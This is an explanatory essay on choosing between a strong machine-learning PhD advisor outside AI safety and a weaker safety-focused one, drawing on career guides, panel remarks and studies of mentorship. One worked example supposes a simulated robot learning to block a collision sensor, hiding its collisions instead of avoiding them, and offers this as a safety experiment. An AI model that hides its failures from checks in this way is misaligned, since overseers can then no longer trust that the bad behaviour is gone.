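# Choosing a strong machine-learning PhD advisor outside safety when aiming at alignment research

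## What the choice is and what the guides advise

A PhD in machine learning is a common route into research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Alignment is part of AI safety, the wider field of preventing serious harm from AI. A PhD student works for several years under an advisor (in Britain, a supervisor). An applicant who cares about alignment won't always find an advisor who is excellent at research and also works on safety.

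Suppose a student has two offers. One is from a professor of reinforcement learning (training programs by reward) who does careful, honest work, has time for students and teaches them well. This professor has never written a safety paper but would let a student try one. The other is from a professor who works on alignment full time but does weaker research and has less to teach about how to do it. This example is invented, and real offers are less clear-cut. One prospective student, commenting on *How to do a PhD in AI safety*, asked how to trade off topic, supervisor, the university's prestige and proximity to other safety researchers when no single program offers them all.

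The first professor is a *strong advisor*, someone who does high-quality, honest research and has the time and ability to teach it. Fame alone is not enough. This professor is also *safety-sympathetic*, meaning they work on other topics but accept a student's interest in safety and leave room for it. The second professor is *safety-focused*, meaning they have their own AI safety research program.

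### What an advisor does, and for how long

An advisor meets the student regularly, comments on ideas and drafts, helps choose projects and later writes reference letters. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan describe a good one as "more of a mentor than a boss" in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, a 2024 post that mainly gives the opinions of the alignment researcher Adam Gleave. Universities judge professors partly by how their students do, so an advisor has selfish reasons to want the student to publish and land a good research job. Gleave and colleagues think most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week.

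Some students get much of their supervision from someone other than their advisor. AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped newcomers into the field, held a panel of four PhD students on 7 November 2021. One of them, Lewis Hammond, pointed out that postdocs (researchers who already have a PhD) may do most of the supervising in the lab of a busy or high-profile professor. In the 2018 podcast episode *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, Leike, then at DeepMind, advised applicants to find a supervisor with a lot of time for them.

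Students' freedom to choose a topic also varies. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who left a German PhD in technical AI safety, describes professors who hire a student for one project because they have a grant for it. Even a professor who is open to safety research may be unable to let the student work on it if the grant fixes the topic.

The length of the PhD affects how much this matters. In *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, Gleave (2020) says that a PhD takes at least three years in the UK and that up to six is common in the US. Hammond, who was about halfway through a British PhD when he spoke, found it "way too short" and said that a student there needs a concrete reason to extend. Six years leave time to learn on the advisor's topics before turning to safety, but three years leave little time for that.

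British applicants also usually contact a professor and work out a topic before they apply, then write a two- or three-page proposal. A commenter on *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a post from late 2024, said that many American computer science programs have students choose an advisor after admission, but admitted to knowing that field less well. So a student in Britain may need the professor to agree to a safety project before the two have worked together.

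### Whom the advice is for

Advice to favour the better researcher makes most sense for people who want to become *research leads*, who generate and select research ideas and decide how to respond to results. *Research contributors* mainly carry out projects that others have chosen. The distinction comes from the *FAQ* (2021) by Rohin Shah, a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind. Charlie Rogers-Smith copied almost all of the *FAQ*'s descriptions of the roles into *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022).

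The line between leads and contributors isn't sharp. Leads need some skill at running projects, and contributors need some skill at deciding what to try next. But most leads have a PhD because, according to Rogers-Smith's guide, PhDs teach research skills that are hard to learn in other ways. The guide also counts ten people without PhDs who, as of April 2022, were doing a lead's work and clearly deserved funding. One of the skills PhDs teach is *research taste*, the ability to judge in advance whether a research question is worth pursuing. Students build it largely through feedback on their ideas.

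Gleave divides the skills of technical AI research into software engineering, turning ideas into working models, setting research direction, and theory. Good software engineers can typically learn to build models. He writes that learning to set research direction or do theory takes a long time and involves working with experienced researchers in a PhD or an industrial lab. Someone who mainly wants to build and run experiments therefore has less reason to take either offer. Gleave thinks academia is far from ideal for learning engineering, since advisors care mostly about research direction and fellow students are "at best adequate engineers". The 2024 post recommends that such people work as research engineers on a great team.

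### Program quality before topic

The guides are all opinion from people in or near the field, and none measures how students of the two kinds of advisor turn out. Gleave's guide, dated July 2020, states a priority most clearly. He was then a PhD candidate at the University of California, Berkeley, with some experience of PhD admissions. He tells applicants to aim for top groups and to put program quality ahead of the freedom to pursue topics they consider important. He says applicants who get no offer from a top group should probably spend another year or two gaining research experience and try again.

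He gives four reasons:

- Only the top universities have professors across the whole range of AI research. Students very often change topic once they know the field better, and a lone great professor at a lesser university ties them to one subject.
- A lot of the value of a PhD comes from conversations with the other students.
- In "hot" areas it is hard to keep up from published papers alone, so a student has to be in a top group to compete.
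- Prestige still seems to matter when universities hire professors.

These reasons for choosing a program apply only partly to a choice between two professors. If both offers come from the same department, most of them don't help the student decide, because the other professors, the fellow students and the name on the degree are the same either way. Early access to unpublished work can still matter, but it can favour either professor. A leading reinforcement-learning group hears early about reinforcement learning, but a student who wants early news of alignment research may get more of it from the safety-focused group. If the offers come from different universities, the reasons matter more, and they favour the better program, whichever professor is there.

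Gleave reports that opinions differ on how much the research topic matters. A PhD is long enough for the research itself to do some good, but students are likely to be much more productive near the end than at the start, so it may be better to put learning first. He still "strongly" encourages applicants to work on beneficial AI (his name for the field) at least part-time during the PhD, so spending several years without doing any safety work would go against his guide. He expects most advisors to allow this part-time work, especially in the later years, and advises settling it with them ahead of time. He also thought that applicants could increasingly avoid choosing between a strong advisor and a safety topic by finding a great advisor whose machine-learning work also connects to safety.

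### The 2021 panel

The students on the AI Safety Support panel came closer to addressing the choice between two professors when someone asked how to pick a supervisor at a university where nobody works directly on safety. Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, answered that applicants can put too much weight on finding a supervisor who works explicitly on safety and too little on finding a good one. He argued that much relevant research isn't labeled as safety. In his view, people who work on deep networks, AI policy or algorithmic justice are mostly trying to make these systems work better for us, and explicit safety papers differ from theirs mainly in framing and emphasis.

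If the difference is mostly framing, a student of the first professor gives up little and can supply the framing on their own. Some alignment researchers think the difference is much deeper and regard a PhD outside alignment as a mistake.

Hammond, answering the same question, said he knew a number of people who wanted to work on safety eventually and were doing AI PhDs with no direct safety work, to build their skills and be in a strong position later. He was describing this path more than recommending it.

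Pablo Moreno and Rachel Freedman put more weight on fit and freedom. Moreno studied at a university where, he said, no one really knew about AI safety. He too put a good supervisor first, but for support and to avoid burnout. He then looked for a supervisor who was open to new topics and would let him go to safety camps and conferences to meet researchers. Failing that, he would choose one who teaches skills needed later for safety work, such as reinforcement learning or work with large language models.

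Freedman, at Berkeley, told applicants to look for a lab with good collaborators, a good adviser and topics relevant to their interests. She thought the lab did not need to be in one of the top four programs, because safety work had become acceptable in labs with no explicit safety orientation. In her view, a top program was worth the effort only if all the labs the applicant wanted were there, as they had been for her.

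This is in tension with Gleave's advice to wait a year or two for a top group. A reply to an applicant in the comments on *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* goes further than Freedman and recommends thinking more about advisors with aligned interests than about universities, though the intellectual environment matters too. Freedman and the commenter both play down the program's rank, which is easily confused with the advisor's strength, but neither argues for a weak advisor.

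### Before the PhD and during it

The panel was bluntest about advisor versus topic when asked whether undergraduates should prefer research problems tied to AI safety or good advisors on topics where they can make the most progress. Casper said he would generally lean toward the good advisor and do safety work on the side. Hammond said students should "fairly strongly" prioritise good, important advisors on good projects, because the likely goal of undergraduate research is a place on a competitive master's or PhD program.

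Hammond's reason no longer applies after admission, because someone choosing a PhD advisor already has a place and is choosing several years of work. Casper's reason, that a good advisor helps a student build experience and a record, applies better to this choice.

Rogers-Smith explicitly gives different advice for research before a PhD and for the PhD itself. Before a PhD, he tells people to find a good supervisor who has time for them, work on a topic that supervisor finds interesting, and not worry about whether it helps with alignment. He says a PhD "looks much better" if the student can do work that is directly or instrumentally useful for alignment, and worse if they can't.

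He poses that question to people weighing a PhD against a job, so it doesn't settle which of two advisors to choose. "Instrumentally" also leaves room for a thesis on methods that alignment research will need. Elsewhere in the guide, he writes that the most important thing for becoming a good research lead is mentorship from a great researcher, with practice in a good environment. His advice therefore gives a student with two offers reasons to choose either advisor.

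Richard Ngo's *AGI safety career advice* tells people with little research experience to make finding the best possible mentor their main priority, for instance in a professor's lab, because alignment is short of mentors. This advice may well apply to a first-year PhD student. Similarly, Gleave and colleagues say that PhD students can start with other people's ideas and projects outside safety, but should move towards their own safety-relevant ideas after the first year or two. On that plan, working on the first professor's topics does little harm early on, but the student must be free to leave them later.

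In its career review *AI safety technical research* (published June 2023, updated August 2024), the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours discusses both supervisor and topic. How much a student learns depends on the supervisor, and it can be really difficult to tell in advance whether a supervisor is a good choice. All else equal, a PhD on something that seems useful for safety is also probably better for the student's career, and the research itself might do some good.

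The two offers differ in more than topic, and the review doesn't say how much supervision a student should give up for a better topic. The 2024 post suggests asking about the supervisor's quality as a researcher, skill as a mentor, interest in safety and flexibility, but doesn't weight them. A safety topic guarantees little by itself. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is one person's account of leaving a German program unhappy, unproductive and no longer convinced that the work would have an impact, despite having a safety topic.

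### How far the guides are independent and current

The guides have overlapping contributors as well as similar opinions, so where they agree, they should count as closer to one opinion than to four. Gleave and Shah both reviewed the 80,000 Hours article, and Rogers-Smith helped with it. Rogers-Smith also wrote a guide, copying material from Gleave and Shah and thanking both for feedback.

The guides' practical details have aged faster than their general advice. Gleave's guide is still dated 2020 but mentions Anthropic and Redwood Research, both founded in 2021, so he must have edited it later. Its lists of labs and residency programs are now out of date. Google merged Google Brain into DeepMind in 2023, and the Future of Humanity Institute, which Gleave gave as a reason to consider Oxford, closed in 2024. What Rogers-Smith wrote in 2022 about which companies require a PhD may also be out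 of date. 80,000 Hours announced a revised edition of its general career guide in 2026, as a book with a large updated section on AI. For names of professors, 80,000 Hours' *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety* is a newer place to start than Gleave's list and includes entries at Brown, Harvard, MIT, Northeastern and Princeton.

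## How a strong advisor trains a researcher

The argument for accepting the reinforcement-learning professor's offer depends on how people learn to tell promising research ideas from poor ones. One way, according to Gleave and colleagues, is through a mentor's feedback. Testing an idea can easily take a student six months, but an experienced mentor should have an immediate sense of how promising it is. A student who brings the mentor an idea every week can therefore get weekly feedback and drop the bad ideas before spending months on them.

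The mentor also gives reasons, which the student tries to learn. After enough of these conversations, the student can predict what the mentor will say about a new idea and why. Gleave advises learning to predict as many good researchers as possible, including other professors, postdocs and promising senior students, because each analyses projects differently. Eventually the student will start to disagree with the advisor, which Gleave treats as a sign that the student is becoming a research lead.

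### How much feedback a student gets

Suppose a student tests one idea every six months and discusses one new idea a week with their advisor, 50 weeks a year. Over a five-year PhD, the student gets 10 results and 250 opinions from the advisor.

A mentor's opinion of an idea is less informative than a result, because the mentor can be wrong. Information theory gives a rough comparison. Suppose half of all ideas are good, a finished project always reveals whether its idea was good, and the mentor's mistakes are random. Each finished project then gives one bit of information. An opinion that is right with probability *p* gives 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits, which is zero if the mentor does no better than a coin flip and one if the mentor is never wrong.

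| Source of feedback | Verdicts in five years | Share correct | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished projects | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Good judge, weekly | 250 | 70% | about 30 |
| Poorer judge, weekly | 250 | 60% | about 7 |
| Good judge, monthly | 60 | 70% | about 7 |

The percentages are made up to illustrate that an advisor's judgment and time both matter. In this example, an advisor with good judgment who sees the student once a month teaches no more than one with poorer judgment who sees the student every week. The model leaves out the advisor's reasons for each judgment, which may be the most useful part. It also assumes that the advisor's mistakes are random. If an advisor always overrates the same kind of idea, more meetings will only teach the student to overrate it too, so it helps to hear from several researchers.

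A mentor's opinion also matters less when experiments are quick. Gleave thinks working without a mentor may be only a modest disadvantage in fields like mechanistic interpretability (working out how a neural network computes its outputs), where a researcher can soon see whether an idea is working. The disadvantage is much greater when projects take a long time to build.

A commenter on the post, who has a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, doubted that PhD students get this much practice. They estimated that students usually spend less than 1% of their working time developing and evaluating research programs. Over a five-year PhD, at 40 hours a week and 50 weeks a year, 1% is 100 hours, or 24 minutes a week. That is enough for a short weekly talk about an idea if the advisor makes time for it, but the commenter thought that most advisors are too stressed to spend much time training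 students.

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* similarly complains that students often work alone, may meet their supervisor once a week, and learn whether a project worked long after finishing it. Companies and non-profits typically offer more check-ins, though the author thinks a great mentor matters more than the type of workplace.

The same author points out that a supervisor may not be an expert in the student's specific area. This could be a problem for a student doing a safety project with the reinforcement-learning professor, whose predictions are probably less reliable for, say, interpretability than for reinforcement learning. Those predictions are also mostly about whether a project will work, rather than its theory of impact (how the result would make AI safer).

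### Habits that carry over to other topics

Students also learn basic research habits that are useful on almost any topic. In a reply to a critic, Gleave named three that a PhD "will absolutely drill into you":

- comparing a new method with a baseline, usually a simpler or existing method
- repeating an experiment with several random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made in training
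- reporting confidence intervals, which show how uncertain a result is.

One lucky run can make a new method look better than the baseline. Suppose the new method scores 82 on a test and the baseline scores 78. Across five seeds, the new method scores 82, 74, 79, 77 and 73, and the baseline scores 78, 75, 80, 76 and 76. Both average 77, and the 95% confidence interval for the new method runs from about 72 to 82. An alignment researcher testing whether a training method makes a model more honest could be misled by a single run in the same way.

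Gleave says these habits are "remarkably often missing" from the work of people in AI safety who have neither done a PhD nor had close mentoring from an experienced researcher. But he says students can learn them without a stellar advisor. The habits are therefore a better reason to do a PhD than to choose the first professor over the second, unless the second professor's own papers lack them.

Writing is another skill that carries over. PhD students have to publish, so they learn to write conference papers and defend their work. Gleave thinks this helps safety researchers reach people beyond their colleagues and the readers of LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of alignment. It may also help them persuade other machine-learning researchers that safety matters.

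Much of the day-to-day teaching comes from other members of the lab, so they matter when a student compares offers. In many well-run labs, new students work closely with a senior student or postdoc before they work independently. Gleave recommends starting with whoever can give frequent, detailed feedback on experiments and write-ups, possibly a junior professor with plenty of time.

### What makes an advisor strong

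Leike and Rogers-Smith both stress that an advisor should have time for the student, which a busy professor may not. Hammond described supervision being left to postdocs. This isn't always bad, since a good postdoc may teach better than a professor who is always travelling. But the student should then judge the offer by the postdoc, who may leave before the PhD is over.

An advisor's honesty matters too. The sharpest criticism in the comments on the post by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan was that many PhDs teach students bad methods and bad ways of drawing conclusions. The commenter added that PhDs sometimes reward fraud, encourage writing to sound smart rather than to be clear, and make people possessive about ideas. The commenter thought almost any other job would prepare someone better for research if their only option was an advisor who doesn't do clear, honest, high-quality research.

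Gleave thought there were enough good advisors that students shouldn't compromise. He told applicants to read an advisor's work closely and question the advisor's current students before accepting an offer. He warned that some labs put publishing above everything else, ignore fraud, hide results that don't replicate, or have a toxic culture.

But he disagreed that almost any other job would be better. He had seen plenty of people work under advisors who fell short in one or more of these ways, and most became fine researchers. He conceded that universities might have selected people who would have done well anyway. He also noted that students learn from classes, labmates, postdocs and peer review, and that part of their job is to decide whom to listen to.

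Both sides offered only personal impressions. Gleave's reply also weakens the case for choosing the stronger advisor. If most students do fine under a flawed advisor, a student who chooses the safety-focused professor may lose less than the guides imply, at least if that professor is honest and the department is good.

Leaving academia doesn't solve the problem of bad methods either. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how safety researchers have built their own system for training people and publishing work, and suggests they may be creating new problems as they escape those of academia.

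### What happened when departments lost their best professors

The better evidence on mentoring comes from other sciences, mostly mathematics, physics, chemistry and biomedicine. None of these studies compares safety-focused advisors with others, and they mostly measure success by citations, prizes and academic careers, which may have little to do with making AI safer.

Good students tend to go to good professors, so their later success may not be due to the teaching. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) avoids this problem by studying a historical event that removed professors for reasons unrelated to their students' talent. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service. By the end of 1934, German universities had dismissed 41 of their 224 mathematics professors. Göttingen lost 10 of 17 and the University of Berlin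 5 of 13, while Hamburg and Munich lost none. Most of the dismissed professors soon emigrated, so they could hardly keep supervising unofficially, and most vacancies took years to fill.

Waldinger used data on 690 people who received mathematics PhDs in Germany between 1923 and 1938. He scored each professor by the citations to their articles in top journals from 1925 to 1932, then averaged the scores within each department. He compared changes in students' outcomes in departments whose average the dismissals raised or lowered with changes in other departments, controlling for lasting differences between departments and for graduation year.

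| Outcome | All students | Effect of one standard deviation better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Average lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, and this design deals with the sorting of students better than the other studies of mentoring do. But Waldinger measured whole departments, not individual advisors, so the results support Gleave's advice to aim for a top program more directly than they support choosing the better of two professors. The measure also covers only research output, so a much-cited professor who neglected students counted as highly as one who taught them well.

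Waldinger argues that the results are still informative because German mathematicians of the time published in journals and went to conferences much as researchers do now. Machine learning differs in that experiments need computing power and large groups often write papers together.

He also mentions a study of individual supervisors, in which Van Ours and Ridder (2003) found that economics PhD students at three Dutch universities were less likely to drop out and more likely to finish if their supervisors were more active in research. This is closer to the choice between two professors, but the correlation may arise because more active researchers attract better students.

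### Students of future prizewinners

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) came closer to measuring an individual mentor's effect. The researchers followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics who published between 1960 and 2017. They grouped mentors who were similar on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. The researchers reasoned that this future prizewinner already had an unusual skill, but that applicants couldn't see it from the record, so all the mentors in a group should have attracted equally able students.

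They then compared the students, counting only those of the future prizewinners who graduated before the prize. The paper's summary gives a two- to fourfold increase in the chance of top honours, but the figure depends on the analysis:

| Student's later success | Raw ratio | Ratio after further controls |
|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Joined the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 |
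| Became a "superstar" (both, plus top-quarter citations) | 5.4 | 1.5 |

The estimates in the last column are more cautious. They may even be too low, because the controls include the student's own citations, which good mentoring could increase.

The students of the two kinds of mentor got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, and their IQs didn't differ significantly in a sample that had IQ data. Roberta Sinatra, a researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, praised the study in Chemistry World for its careful treatment of other possible explanations. But professors also choose their students, and someone unusually good at choosing research problems may also be good at choosing applicants. Matching the professors' records can't rule that out. A prizewinner may also help former students win prizes, for example by nominating them.

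The benefit took about ten years after graduation to appear. Until then, students of the future prizewinners had weaker records than the others, averaging 28 citations a year against 37. Ma and colleagues suggest that these students' work took longer to be recognized, in which case it may have been good all along. But if their skill took that long to produce good work, it would be much less useful to someone who expects AI to transform society within ten or fifteen years.

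The researchers think mentors may pass on tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people tend to learn face to face. It could include how to choose problems, frame questions, answer reviewers and present results. This explanation resembles Gleave's account of learning to predict a mentor, but the study didn't measure what mentors passed on to students.

The study by Ma and colleagues does give some support to the advice about time. Other things equal, students did worse when their mentor had more students, which Ma and colleagues treat as a sign that each one got less attention. *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Nunes Amaral, 2010) found that protégés of mentors who trained few people went on to train 37% more people than expected. Because it measured the number of people trained, it provides little evidence about the quality of anyone's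 research.

### How far to move from the advisor's topics

A student who learns reinforcement learning and then moves to alignment leaves the advisor's main topic. Ma and colleagues found that students were more successful when they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote a smaller share of their papers with the mentor. This is encouraging for someone who plans to take the first offer and change topic later, though the most able and confident researchers may also be the most likely to go their own way, so changing topic may not be what made them successful.

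An advisor may sincerely want a student to do well and still think of success as staying in the field. Ma and colleagues cite an older survey that asked 62 highly productive mentors about their most successful protégés. The mentors overwhelmingly named people whose careers were essentially identical to their own.

Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Exaptation*, reached a different conclusion about how far to move from a mentor's topics. They used half a million mentorship records from chemistry, neuroscience and physics between 1960 and 2021. For each mentor and student, they linked papers that later work had cited together and treated each cluster of linked papers as a topic. They then calculated the share of the student's topics that the mentor had never worked on. A student with four topics, three of them shared with the mentor, scores a quarter.

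In this study, students whose work differed moderately from their mentor's had the greatest long-term impact, and those at either extreme had less. Most of the top 20% of students by citations mixed the mentor's topics with new ones. They were less likely than other students to stay entirely on the mentor's topics, and slightly less likely to abandon them completely.

Both studies link less success to staying too close to a mentor and to writing many papers with them. They disagree about whether moving further away always helps, perhaps partly because their methods differ. Ma and colleagues fitted a straight-line relationship between topic difference and the log odds of success, which can't show a peak in the middle. They also looked at prizes and other top honours, while Xing and colleagues looked at citations. Yifang Ma worked on both papers, so the teams weren't fully independent.

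If the later result applies to machine learning, a student would do best to bring something useful from the advisor's field into alignment. Someone trained in reinforcement learning could study how reward-trained systems learn to exploit flaws in their rewards. A student whose advisor works on faster database searches would have less to build on. But both studies cover whole careers, so they don't show when to move into alignment or whether a PhD thesis should already be on it.

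### Learning from more than one mentor

The PhD advisor needn't be a researcher's most important mentor. In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) studied 18,856 researchers, mostly in neuroscience and other biomedical fields, who had trained as both graduate students and postdocs. Postdoctoral mentors mattered more for their later success than graduate mentors did, and researchers who combined ideas from the two also did better. This suggests that one possible route is a machine-learning PhD followed by a job with a safety researcher, although the study excluded anyone who never became a postdoc.

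A student could also have two supervisors. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) examined the careers of more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Those with several PhD supervisors later supervised more PhD students, on average, than those with one. When the supervisors had very different expertise, their students were more likely to supervise many people and also more likely to supervise none. Adding a safety researcher as a second supervisor could therefore be riskier if the two supervisors' work has little in common.

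A mentor's group can matter about as much as the mentor. *Birth of prominent scientists* used data from 1984 to 2001 and found that researchers who started out with a highly productive scientist were about 2.5 times as likely to become highly productive themselves. Those who collaborated early with someone from a highly productive group had almost the same advantage. Both results concern output, and they may partly reflect strong groups picking promising newcomers.

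Different mentors may also help with different things. *How Mentoring Networks Shape Early-Career Grant Success* (Setiono, Ho and Lambert, 2026) studied researchers with career-development awards from the US National Institutes of Health. These award holders linked their publications and grants to their research mentors, but more often got career and personal support from others, such as coaches and sponsors. They had already won competitive awards, so they may have been unusually good at finding help. A new PhD student who knows nobody in AI safety may need an advisor who can make the first introductions.

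## What an advisor outside safety does not teach

Gleave and colleagues recommend a PhD to most people who want to become research leads, but they concede that it leaves out an important skill. By default, a PhD trains students to predict whether a project will work but does very little to help them evaluate its theory of impact, or whether the result would matter for safety. Students probably get some practice at this if other people in their program care about alignment.

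Judging whether a project will work and judging whether its success would matter can favour different projects. Suppose one project has an 80% chance of working and, if it works, a 1% chance of changing how anyone builds AI. For another, those chances are 30% and 10%. The first is the better bet for a paper, but the second is almost four times as likely to change how anyone builds AI (3% against 0.8%). These figures are made up, and real ones would be guesses, but a student who has only practised predicting what will work will tend to choose the first.

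### A publishable project with no theory of impact

Suppose a student wants to train a simulated robot to carry boxes without hitting the walls. A sensor counts collisions, and the student's new training method penalizes the robot for each one. The robot hits walls 30% less often than with the best existing method and works just as fast. A good conference might well accept the paper.

The reinforcement-learning professor from the two offers would improve the student's paper by asking whether the student tuned the existing method as carefully as the new one, and whether the gain holds up in other simulated buildings. The professor might also remember a similar method that failed when robots had to pass through narrow doors.

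The safety-focused professor would ask what harm from advanced AI the method could prevent, and who would use it. The student might say that advanced AI should avoid accidents too, but that is too vague to be a theory of impact. The method only deals with harms that someone has anticipated and that a sensor can count. The professor might suggest an experiment in which the robot can block the sensor, to test whether it learns from the penalty to avoid collisions or to hide them.

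That version has a theory of impact. If penalising bad behaviour in training leads models to hide it, developers who do so should be less reassured when the behaviour seems to disappear, and should look for other ways to check for it.

The reinforcement-learning professor might think of the same experiment because it is interesting. But the job gives them little reason to ask about impact, so the student can't count on them to raise the question.

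The safety-focused professor's answers may also be wrong. A student finds out within months whether a method works, but people may not learn for many years, if ever, whether a result made AI safer. People who judge theories of impact therefore get few chances to correct their mistakes. A student can learn from this professor which questions to ask, but has less reason to trust the professor's answers.

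### How publishing and grants affect the choice of topic

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* gives the most detailed complaint about academic incentives. Jan Wehner probably wrote it, since replies to readers under the essay also appear among his comments on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. His career fits too, as he now works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and its profile *Jan Wehner* says he was a PhD candidate at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, where he worked on the safety and interpretability of language models.

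Wehner argues that academics' need for grants affects what they study. A funding committee looks for papers in prestigious journals and topics it considers worth funding, so many researchers crowd into fashionable areas. When they hear a new idea, they often ask first whether it would make a popular, publishable paper. The original robot project does well by that standard, but the sensor experiment might do worse because it has no standard benchmark or existing method to beat.

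Academics may also be too far from AI companies to know which problems are urgent. People inside a company hear about safety problems as they arise, while academics, Wehner says, often "invent a problem, convince themselves it's important" and spend years on it. He makes an exception for fundamental research, which nobody expects to be useful right away.

These complaints also apply to the safety-focused professor, who needs grants and papers too. Safety has become fashionable. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls safety a "super, super hot topic". That should make sympathetic advisors easier to find, but it also gives professors and students a reason to label work like the robot project as safety.

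In a reply to the 2021 post *How to PhD*, a fourth-year machine-learning PhD student at Berkeley argued that incentives are misaligned everywhere, not just in academia, so people should first work out what they want to do instead of looking for a place with good incentives. This is reasonable advice for someone who already knows which safety problems matter. A new student often doesn't, and an advisor outside safety won't be much help in finding out.

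### What a sympathetic advisor can offer

An advisor who is sympathetic to safety may not be able to teach a student to judge impact, but can let the student learn it from someone else by allowing them to choose a safety project, go to alignment workshops, spend a summer interning with a safety team and write papers with people outside the lab. Some of this has drawbacks for the advisor. A student who is away all summer isn't working on the lab's next paper, and an outside co-author may pull the project away from what the advisor knows.

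Gleave and colleagues say that a student with a hands-off advisor can work on almost any topic. Three to five years of funding is enough to try at least two ambitious, risky research agendas. But they say many people waste the opportunity on low-risk, incremental work. A student who gets freedom but no advice on safety research could easily do the same.

Wehner is more sceptical that students have this freedom. Some professors hire for a fixed project, and others micromanage. Even without such limits, a student probably won't pursue an idea that the supervisor hates, however good it is. This is a particular problem for safety ideas, because an advisor who doesn't know the field may reject them for being unfamiliar.

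One commenter on the post by Gleave and colleagues advised new students that "you don't actually have to do what the professor says." That may be true, and a student can ignore an advisor now and then, but it would be hard to do a whole thesis that way because the professor writes the reference letters and often decides who gets the lab's computing time.

### The case for only doing alignment PhDs

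Another commenter on the same post thought that people motivated by existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) should generally do a PhD only if it directly contributes to alignment. On this view, the student with two offers could accept the first only if the thesis itself would be on alignment.

The commenter gave no reasons for the remark, which they made in passing while defending PhDs against a different objection. They argued that if a PhD made someone's research three times as good, it could be worth doing even if it left only half as much time for research afterwards.

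The commenter with a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, who doubted that students get much practice at developing ideas, wrote that a student outside safety has "just wasted most of 5 years" on work that is only loosely relevant. They thought their own PhD had probably been worth it, but because of what they learned about the subject rather than the research training. Someone else pointed out that PhD students spend most of their time on research, so they give up much less by doing a PhD if that research is on safety, as Stephen Casper's is.

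Together, these comments make a serious case against the first offer. A student working on alignment contributes to the field while learning, which a student working on something else does not. The stronger advisor's training therefore has to be better by enough to make up for the lost alignment research, less practice in judging impact, and the chance that the student never returns to safety.

Building skills outside safety can still be worth it. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), Alex Lawsen did not rule out PhDs done purely to build skills, though he thought they looked worse if powerful AI is very close. The lost research may also be small at first, because new students rarely produce much of value on any topic, but it grows as the student improves. By the fourth year, the student could be doing useful alignment research, and would learn only a little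 more from another paper on robots. So lost research is a much stronger objection to a whole thesis outside safety than to a first year or two.

### Drifting away from safety

In an email published as *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) and circulating by May 2018, the researcher Andrew Critch objected to telling people who care about safety to go into capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable. He worried about what students would tell themselves. Much of a reinforcement-learning group's work would probably count as capabilities research.

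He was mainly afraid that these people would feel pressure to pretend, to themselves or to others, that their work was relevant to safety. He thought companies and departments would fill with people who were "concerned about safety" but weren't working on it, and everyone would feel safer than they should. He was less worried that these people would speed up AI.

Critch had seen this among environmentalists, some of whom study the roots of an obscure tree and say they are working on climate change. When he asked how the research would help, they said it might help with one thing, which might help with another, which might help with the climate. He contrasted them with scientists who had roughly estimated their own chances of finding a bacterium that could safely remove excess carbon from the air. The student with the robot could make the same mistake as the environmentalists, especially if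 the paper has "safe" in its title.

But Critch made an exception for very junior researchers who use general AI research to improve their skills until they can contribute to safety. He advised them to get into a good graduate school for AI, learn whatever would help them personally understand safety better, and not worry too early about contributing. Once they were ready, they should turn to safety research directly. Someone could follow this advice by accepting the first offer and saying honestly that the robot project was for practice.

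A commenter replied that the line between capabilities and safety is less clear than Critch suggested. Getting AI systems to learn from less data looks like capabilities research, but it might also help them learn human values from a few examples. The commenter wasn't sure whether safety researchers should work on it. Critch's test still works for such borderline topics, since the student can try to explain how the result would help and put rough odds on each step.

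Rogers-Smith worried that people who leave safety to build skills may never switch back. Nobody in these discussions has measured how often that happens. The worry seems plausible, since after a few years a student's papers, friends and job offers will mostly come from the advisor's field.

One precaution is to decide in advance when to reconsider. Before starting the PhD, Wehner committed to reviewing later whether it was still right and to being ready to leave, which he says made it easier to quit. A student who accepts the first offer could, for example, agree with the advisor to review the thesis topic after the second year.

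### Getting safety advice elsewhere

A student can find most of what the first professor leaves out, but usually not in one place.

| Remedy | What it can replace | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A safety researcher as co-mentor | Regular opinions on whether a result would matter | The co-mentor may lose interest or run out of time |
| A reading group | Practice in criticising theories of impact | The members may all be beginners |
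| Time at a safety hub | Informal conversations and introductions | Most hubs are in the San Francisco Bay Area or London |
| An internship on a safety team | Contact with people who might use the research | It takes time away from the thesis |
| A fellowship | A mentor and a first safety project | It is much shorter than a PhD |

A co-mentor doesn't need to know everything the advisor knows. Gleave and colleagues suggest writing up the best ideas as proposals of one or two pages. Safety researchers can then comment on how each result would help, while researchers outside safety can comment on whether the project is feasible and technically interesting. For the sensor experiment, the reinforcement-learning professor could judge whether the robot would learn to block the sensor, and the co-mentor could judge whether the result would matter for safety.

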